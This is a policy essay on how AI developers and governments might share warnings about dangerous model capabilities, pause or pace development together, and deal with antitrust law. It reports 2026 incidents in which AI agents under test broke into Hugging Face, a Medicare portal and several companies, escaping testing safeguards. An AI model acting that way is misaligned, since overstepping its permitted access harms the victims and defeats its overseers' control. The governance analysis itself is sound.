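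Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed also complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report everything to avoid liability, or to report too little because they fear that a report will fall outside any legal protection. The plan would start with the most advanced models, but O'Brien and colleagues expected weaker models to catch up and thought the system might then need more finders. With a shared dangerous capability, this could happen within months.

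*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) presents a related proposal, by 34 authors, for an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The proposal covers flaws, such as jailbreaks, rather than capabilities, but the reasoning is similar because a flaw in one model is often present in others. Many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one of the affected developers. Under the proposal, they would fill in a standard form, and the center would send it to everyone who needed it, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw later.

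Longpre and Appel's version is better at reaching many companies and at protecting outsiders. They want developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, because terms of service can otherwise deter people from looking for flaws. O'Brien and colleagues give more thought to who acts on a report once it arrives. The standard form would also need changes before anyone used it to report dangerous capabilities. Researchers use it to explain how to reproduce a flaw, which helps a developer fix a jailbreak, but for a dangerous capability those instructions are the part most worth keeping secret.

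Some pieces of these plans exist, although nobody has joined them together.

| Part | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory reports of capabilities to the US government | A 2023 executive order required some, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| A single coordinator | None, though many developers have separate voluntary channels to the government |
| Government tests before release | Voluntary agreements with several developers |
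| A lead agency for each danger | The NSA took the lead on cryptography, without a published rule |
| A private channel between developers | The Frontier Model Forum's, for six companies |
| A center for flaws that affect several developers | Still a proposal, as far as is publicly known |

*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a congressional subcommittee in June, discusses the separate channels between developers and the government. Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. He may be right about speed. But he also said that the newest models' hacking skills had followed a trend visible for nearly two years, and that policymakers' awareness of it had been "relatively low." That is a fairly serious criticism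 of the channels he wants to build on. When each developer talks to the government separately, somebody still has to compare the reports to see that a capability is shared.

### What developers tell one another

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as narrow in scope and restricted to member firms. It covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern," which could cause large-scale harm. These capabilities include helping with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and acting autonomously. The agreement is the only known standing arrangement under which one developer might tell another that its model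 can do something dangerous.

Members may use what they receive only for nine safety purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This limit is hard to maintain in practice because a test for a capability also measures progress toward it. A company that builds such a test could have its research team use it to train a more capable model.

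Some evidence suggests that members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, and mentioned collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for handling risky prompts about biology and hacking. In April 2026 members also exchanged information about distillation, according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*.

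But all the specific examples are about protecting models from outsiders, a threat the members share. The Forum has given no example of one member warning the others about a capability, and no figures for how often it happens. It would have good reasons to keep such warnings confidential, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that there have been none. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see how the Forum enforces it, if it does at all.

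The agreement also leaves out important developers, including xAI and all Chinese companies, which are not members of the Forum. The Forum said in February that it intended to try sharing information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on that. So if Anthropic told the Forum about a dangerous capability, five competitors might check their models for it, but the developers of the most widely copied open-weight models would not be told.

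### Two incidents in 2026

Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents show how slowly news of a danger can reach the people who need it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal details, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

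| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| Victim announces a break-in | July 16, without naming OpenAI | Not before OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI detects it | July 19 | Mid-August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public learns of OpenAI's part | July 21 | September 23 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the breach one day after noticing it, Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *‘Unprecedented event’*. OpenAI then published preliminary findings before its investigation was finished. It said it wanted to help defenders understand the attack and judge what models can now do, as quoted by Common Dreams. OpenAI thus regarded the incident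 as evidence of a capability that others ought to know about.

OpenAI handled the Medicare case differently. It said it delayed its notice after spotting the activity because it was "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent the notice to a public mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, checked once a day. The agency took until September 15 to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, and until September 22 to ask OpenAI for details, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian's reporting. OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

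The notice came 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI spent about eight weeks unaware of what its agent had done, then nearly four weeks investigating. A strict notification deadline would have removed most of the delay from the investigation, but only better monitoring could have shortened the eight weeks before it. The agency was also slow after it received the notice, which shows that recipients need to be ready for warnings too.

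OpenAI was quick to disclose the attack that the victim already knew about, but slow to disclose the other. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the difference may be because the Hugging Face attack was more recent and more serious. Still, a developer is under the least pressure to disclose an attack when nobody else has noticed it, which is when the victim most needs to be told.

The Hugging Face disclosure also led two companies to discover incidents they had missed for weeks or months. It prompted Anthropic to review its past tests, more than 140,000 of them by SMARTmania's account. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies. The attacks had begun in April, and two of the three victims learned of them only when Anthropic told them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped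 testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a similar review of its own records.

Amodei wanted every frontier developer to respond this way. He thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, and wrote that each developer should act as if it "had happened to them." This is a good principle for shared dangers, because it obliges all developers to test when one of them gives a warning. Compliance is also easy to check, since a regulator could give each developer a month to say whether it had searched its own records and what it had found. At present the principle is only Amodei's opinion, though his company had acted on it before he published it.

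Some critics distrusted the disclosures. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the attack was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News that OpenAI's announcement was "very obviously a PR announcement first." Companies do benefit when the public hears how powerful their models are, which is a reason to have outsiders check their disclosures and to require the dull facts along with the dramatic ones. But it is a poor reason to prefer silence, given what Anthropic found once it looked.

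### The 24-hour rule for outbreaks

Governments have a much firmer duty to warn one another about disease. The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind nearly every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The government must notify the WHO if officials find that at least two of four conditions hold: the effect on public health is serious, the event is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, or there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade.

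The duty to report an outbreak begins before anyone knows how bad it will be, whereas California's reporting deadline for AI generally begins after someone has been harmed. Each country must also have an office that the WHO can reach at any hour, which would have helped Services Australia. If a government keeps quiet, the WHO can take up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. The government owes an initial reply within 24 hours, and if it won't cooperate, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries.

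The regulations work less well at protecting countries that report. In November 2021, South Africa promptly told the world about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Within days, Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa, although the WHO advised against such bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. The regulations require governments to keep restrictions to what the science justifies, but the WHO can't penalize governments that go further.

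Some governments have avoided such penalties by reporting less. Ethiopia has described outbreaks that outside experts took to be cholera as "acute watery diarrhea," a name less likely to scare off tourists and food importers. China was slow to report SARS in 2002 and 2003, but the regulations then in force didn't cover that disease, and its officials had political reasons for secrecy too. Officials in such cases seldom had only one motive, so it is hard to prove that fear of restrictions caused the delay. But the incentive to report less is clear, and AI developers face a similar one.

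In May 2026, the Forum argued that shared information quickly loses its value if companies fear that sharing will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. It asked governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would benefit from that. Taken literally, the request could also let six companies discuss a dangerous capability without the government knowing.

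A month later, a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off a government crackdown on Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). Masnick (2026) wrote that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government about a jailbreak. The Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut down access to them until July 1. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks. Whatever else Amazon did with its finding, other members now have reason to worry that a weakness one of them learns about may reach the government and lead to a product being taken off the market.

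The NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research had the same drawback. Congress could make matters better or worse. The FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, would require incident reports. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) warns policymakers about rules that inadvertently discourage disclosure.

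Giving developers immunity from restrictions when they report a capability would go too far. A travel ban often does little against a virus that has already spread, but restricting a dangerous model may be necessary. Under a fairer rule, the government would test every comparable model after a report and apply the same restrictions to all that have the capability. The developer that reported would then be no worse off than a competitor that had stayed silent.

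### Warnings that give the capability away

A developer may have a more respectable reason than fear of penalties for not warning others. The warning could help a competitor develop the capability or, if it leaked, help an attacker.

Whether a developer should warn a competitor about a capability depends on how likely the competitor's model is to have it already. Suppose that if the model has it, a warning removes 30 units of expected harm because the competitor will then restrict the model. If the model doesn't have it, the warning adds 20 units by showing the competitor what to build. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, warning does more good than harm when 30p > 20(1 − p), or when p is above 40 percent. The case for warning is therefore stronger when more developers have the capability, and weakest for a developer that is far ahead.

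A coordinator could do better by testing the competitor's model before deciding whether to warn. If a warning has a 40 percent chance of helping, warning without testing gains nothing on average. Testing first gains 12 units, because the coordinator warns only when it would help. But this works only if the request for a test doesn't reveal the secret, and a sudden request to test for one odd skill probably would.

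Routine tests on a fixed schedule, such as Toner's quarterly ones, partly solve this problem. If every developer's models go through the same long list of tests each time, nobody can infer from the list that a competitor has just found something. But a capability that nobody had thought of won't be on the list, and adding a test for it would hint that someone has found it. To obscure this, the coordinator could add several new tests at once, or have evaluators who already work inside the companies run the new tests without telling the developers' research teams.

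The existing proposals mostly try to control who receives information and when. O'Brien and colleagues would give defenders early, private access and keep the public out until the defenders have had time to respond. Longpre and Appel would let their center decide how long to delay disclosure of sensitive flaws. The Forum restricts how members use information, and it plans to privately share some safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. These measures reduce the danger from leaks, but they don't help much when the recipient is a competitor, since a company can't make its researchers forget what they have heard.

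People threatened by a capability are easier to warn than competing developers, because they usually need to know less. A hospital needs to know which of its systems to repair and by when, but not which model found the weakness or how. A competing developer can hardly test for a capability without learning roughly what it is.

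## Who must hold back: agreements to pause or slow together

A developer that finds a dangerous capability, or hears of one in a competitor's model, has to decide whether to stop work, but stopping alone is unattractive. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that Anthropic thought was missing (reported in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The obvious remedy is to stop or slow down together, but no developers are publicly known to have agreed to this, and competition law makes such an agreement risky.

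### Coordinated pausing

The first detailed scheme came from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper for the research organization GovAI. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
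4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and puts safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they have reached a safety threshold.

Besides stopping training, developers in a pause would stop releasing similar models, restrict access to those that customers already use, and publish no related research. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether developers should stop doing the research. Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so developers who joined the scheme would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models altogether. That would be a large sacrifice for some companies, and they would make it even if no pause ever happened.

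The paper leaves open what counts as failing and what makes two models "similar." Alaga and Schuett wanted a very high bar for failing because a pause is so intrusive, but they also worried about tests that miss a dangerous model, and they left the level for others to set. They thought the bar for restarting might be higher still, with harder and more varied tests. Similarity could depend on the models' size, design, training data or computing power. A narrow definition would let competitors carry on with models that are about to become dangerous, while a broad one would make them stop work on models that pose no danger.

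The paper says much more about who would make these decisions. It compares four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Developers, by publishing results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
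| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for everyone | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is close to the existing default, and Alaga and Schuett would accept it only as a stopgap. A contract would be more binding, but courts seldom force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could pay the penalty and keep working. Alaga and Schuett suggested that the Frontier Model Forum make pausing a condition of membership. The Forum has since set up its information-sharing agreement, but does not mention a duty to pause in its public description of it.

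They thought the mutual auditor was the most promising version because it would do much of what a law could and developers might accept it. One auditor would apply the same tests and the same standard to every developer. In 2023 they knew of only one organization that could do this, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. A developer might hesitate to let one organization make a judgment that could cost it billions of dollars. In the long run they wanted a legal requirement, the only version that involves an elected government, although they expected that it would take time and that developers would lobby for weaker terms.

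In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But those experts could still disagree about what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous. The question was also about pausing in general, which is much easier to support than pausing because of a competitor's model.

### What a pause costs each developer

Suppose developer X is three months ahead of developer Y and finds a dangerous capability in its newest model. Y's model doesn't have the capability yet, but will when Y reaches X's current level. Both companies advance at the same steady speed unless they pause.

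| Who pauses | Length of X's pause | X's lead afterward | Working time Y loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 2 months | 1 month | None |
| X alone | 4 months | None, and Y leads by 1 month | None |
| X and Y, starting together | 4 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| X at once, Y only on reaching X's level | 4 months | None, and they are level | 1 month |

If X pauses alone for four months, it does little for safety. Y reaches the capability at the end of the third month, while X is still working on its safeguards. By the time X resumes, Y has taken the lead by a month and may have no safeguards.

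If both stop together, X stays ahead and nobody gets past the danger point before X has dealt with it. But if each month of delay costs Y 100 units in sales, a four-month pause costs it 400 units because of a capability that its model doesn't have. Y also loses the chance to overtake X.

In this example, Y's first three months of work are harmless, so Y could continue until it reaches X's level and stop only for the last month. That would cut Y's loss from 400 units to 100. But X would then lose its whole lead, which gives it a reason to keep quiet about what it found. Someone would also need to notice that Y was about to reach the capability, and current tests are better at detecting a capability than at predicting one. Which of these two arrangements applies to Y depends on the definition of a "similar" model, which Alaga and Schuett left open.

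Joint agreements also make each developer pause more often. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of failing a test in any quarter. A developer that pauses only for its own failures stops in 10 percent of quarters. If everyone must stop when anyone fails, it stops in 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent of them. The true figure would be lower, because similar models tend to gain abilities at around the same time. Still, false alarms add up across developers in the same way, and the developer that fails least often has the most reason to object.

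A leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold its competitors in place, and a developer that was behind might want one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett replied that open testing and whistleblower protections would make such deception risky, since several teams within a company would have to cooperate in it. That is a fair answer to outright fraud, but it doesn't help much with a company that times an honest test for when a pause would suit it best.

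### Other objections to coordinated pausing

Politicians most readily object that China would catch up. Alaga and Schuett gave three reasons to think this concern is overblown. Pauses would be short, American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared their own government. The third reason is much less convincing now. By November 2026, Amodei was writing that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The United States could pause once for two months without losing such a lead, but perhaps not three or four times in a row. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests when measured by China's ability to push the frontier forward rather than follow it.

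Progress might also jump when a pause ends. Developers who can't train large models can still improve their methods on small ones, then apply all the improvements at once. Alaga and Schuett proposed designing the pause to slow research on capabilities as well as releases. This is hard to reconcile with their doubts about stopping research, and they admitted that some safety techniques also make models more capable.

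Developers might train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer. Keeping the tests secret would help with this. A developer might also release a different version from the one the auditor examined, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that rents out computing power could check that the released model's parameters match those of the tested one, but this works only if the developer stops changing the model afterward, and most developers don't.

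In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, asked all AI developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this is because none of them could be confident that the others would follow. Coordinated pausing would require less of developers, since they would pause only when a test shows a danger, but they would still need that confidence in each other. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who judges. Alaga and Schuett have good answers only to the question of who judges.

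### From pausing to pacing

In 2026 the debate moved from stopping when a danger appears to pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. The main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of models. The faster this happens, the less time anyone has to test a model before its successor exists.

Around the middle of the year, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same, in a way that each could verify. Scientific American reported that the company gave few specifics and pointed to treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the proposal was genuine and said Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

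In July, employees of the companies made a related appeal called "Pacing the Frontier." More than 1,300 people from every American frontier developer signed it, according to Fist and Khan's *should we pace ai self improvement*, and the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages in support. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and legal tools for pacing, but left the decision to slow down for later.

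Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks of stronger ones. He thought researchers would learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He asked developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and asked governments to seek similar limits with China and other authoritarian states. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating.

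Amodei turned from agreements to legislation in the second part of the essay, on November 30. Two of his five principles would slow developers down. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details, and the table compares them with the other ideas.

| Proposal | Who would slow down | What would trigger it | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer | Anthropic and other leading developers | Not specified | Not specified, but each must be able to check the others |
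| Employees' statement | Developers that automate AI research | Not specified | Not specified, with governments supporting the work on tools |
| Amodei's September essay | Frontier developers in democracies, and later elsewhere | Progress faster than an agreed limit | Companies and governments together |
| Amodei's waiting period | Any frontier developer with a much more capable new model | Having such a model | Congress sets the period, and a qualified agency may extend it |
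| Amodei's capability thresholds | A frontier developer whose safety work lags behind its model | The model passes a threshold without matching safety improvements | A qualified agency |

The waiting period would bar a developer for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except in safety work. This limits how often a company can use each new model to help build the next. Even if training took no time, a company could complete about six of these cycles a year with a 60-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26 cycles a year.

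One advantage of the waiting period over coordinated pausing is that each developer waits because of its own model, so nobody has to receive a warning, judge whether two models are similar, or stop because of somebody else's discovery. In the earlier example, X's model would not delay Y. But the rule doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be, and developers could keep working with their older models while they waited. It also doesn't target any particular danger. If a model could break encryption, customers could use it for that on its first day unless another rule prevented it.

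The capability thresholds deal with that case more directly. Amodei preferred them to limits on computing power, and would have an agency block the training or release of a model that passed a threshold without enough progress on safety. These thresholds resemble the arrangement in which Y stops only on reaching the dangerous level. The essay doesn't specify any thresholds, the same gap that Alaga and Schuett's paper had three years earlier.

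Someone would also have to check that developers were slowing down. In his September essay, Amodei called placing evaluators inside the companies the key step in verifying any promise about pacing. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit such evaluators. According to thezvi, though, the companies have not given them the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see a company's plans may be unable to tell whether a month with little activity reflects a deliberate slowdown.

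Two companies have held back on their own. OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September because of safety concerns, Fladgate reported. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses when they called for tighter rules.

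These decisions give some support to Zuckerberg's view that developers have their own reasons to be careful, and they count against Giansiracusa's suspicion. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. However, Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Google may have had good reason to think those models safe, but its releases show that a developer can't count on competitors to wait.

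Some critics think pacing is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," citing authoritarian states, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. thezvi would like him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would be useful because the argument about authoritarian states wouldn't apply in that case, and he would have to rely on the other two.

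### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on one with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies do not appear to have launched it by early December.

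*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. A fuller Chinese account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

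By that account, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided who could join the Authority or whether it should also run tests itself, which might duplicate the work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

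None of these tasks involves telling anyone to slow down. The Authority could still make a joint pause easier by providing common tests and trusted auditors, both of which Alaga and Schuett's preferred version needs. For now, the reported plans include no trigger for a pause and give nobody the power to order one.

The companies took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Most brokers must belong to FINRA by law, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The new Authority has none of this, so a developer that disliked its rules could presumably quit or refuse to join, and the developers most likely to do that are the ones the others worry about.

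### Why competition law stands in the way

A joint slowdown could also violate competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification. If three carmakers agree to hold back their new models for six months, buyers are left with older cars and the carmakers have less reason to cut prices. An agreement between AI developers to delay their models has the same form.

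Felstead applied this to the versions that Alaga and Schuett compared. Voluntary pausing carries little risk because each company decides for itself, without an agreement. A contract to pause could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. A legal requirement avoids most of the problem because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Felstead also noticed that the commitments, warnings, verification and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold are the same evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement. X could hardly compensate Y for its lost sales either, because a cartel might also pay a competitor to stay out of the market.

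Safety may not be a defense under antitrust law. A society of engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

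The first such case came on September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, when four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, and claim that the companies made the subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow down. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published. They also cite the employees' statement from July as a sign that the coordination began earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

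The plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They don't deny that AI is dangerous. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said it "could kill us all" if private deals between the largest companies control its safety.

The case looks rather weak on the public facts. Praising a competitor's essay is very different from agreeing to delay a product, and Google's run of releases that autumn is hard to reconcile with a promise to slow down. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. The July statement asked for government help, which is about the most cautious step worried employees could take. It has still become evidence against their employers, so company lawyers may well advise staff not to sign the next one.

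Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem. He wrote that the government should mediate, or at least enable, discussions between the companies, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work (reported in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

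Both may be right, because they were partly talking about different things. Altman was discussing how to give people confidence that frontier AI is safe. Companies can do much of that through testing and common standards, which don't require anyone to delay a product. Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress, which carry a much greater legal risk.

Amodei's waiver has met with skepticism. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see it as "moat digging," Fladgate reported. Even if the FTC and the Justice Department promised not to sue, the companies would probably have less protection than they would like, because state attorneys general don't have to follow federal decisions about whom to prosecute, and private plaintiffs could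 still sue, as the four subscribers did.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, surveyed legal routes that might let AI developers agree to a pause without breaking antitrust law, through new guidance from regulators or new legislation. Guidance would be quicker. The FTC and the Justice Department had guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until 2024, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines could explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. That would clarify the companies' legal position, though courts would not have to follow the guidelines.

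Felstead suggested modeling legislation on existing laws about information sharing and joint research. One such law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires judges to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and lets companies that have notified the government of a venture owe only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit over it. This approach would suit joint testing well but a pause less well, because the act protects competitors that do research together, and a pause is an agreement not to do research.

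Congress could also order developers to stop when a model passes a specified threshold. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Amodei's waiting period would work similarly, because each company would be obeying a law without needing an agreement with its competitors. He asked for a waiver in September and for legislation in November, and the second request has a stronger legal basis.

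### Whether joint standards favor the largest companies

Ferguson's remark about moats reflects a common objection to all of these plans. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, argued that regulation for companies that can afford large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker. 李 reported similar worries about the Standards Authority, especially that developers of open models would have little say in its standards. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made the complaint on China's behalf, comparing the proposed agreement to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, Tom's Hardware reported.

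The example of X and Y adds to the suspicion, because X is still three months ahead after a joint pause. Amodei presented this as a benefit when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage," but a company in second place could reasonably see it as a plan to keep that company behind.

The usual answer is that the rules would apply only to companies at the frontier. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, and the Standards Authority does not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in its first round of assessments. Under such rules, the burden falls on the largest companies, and a startup with a modest model carries on as before. The exemption is less help to a developer that is about to reach the frontier, since it will then have to follow standards that its competitors wrote.

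If all developers stop on the same date, the leader keeps its lead, whereas stopping each one when it reaches a set level of capability lets the others catch up and disadvantages the leader most. A government agency could set that level after hearing from smaller developers, which would make it harder for the incumbents to choose one that suits them. A leading company that accepted those terms would have a convincing reply to the charge that it was trying to shut out competitors, though it would have less reason to report the capabilities it finds.

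## Who repairs exposed systems and who pays

When a developer holds back a model, the owners of exposed systems get time to repair them. If they don't use it, the same attacks come some months later with another company's model. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use that time only if somebody tells them what to fix and they have the staff and money to fix it. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, is the largest test so far of whether defenders have what they need.

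### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

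Anthropic selected organizations that could repair the flaws and gave them the model. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. $1.5 million of the donation went to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers had repaired Log4j.

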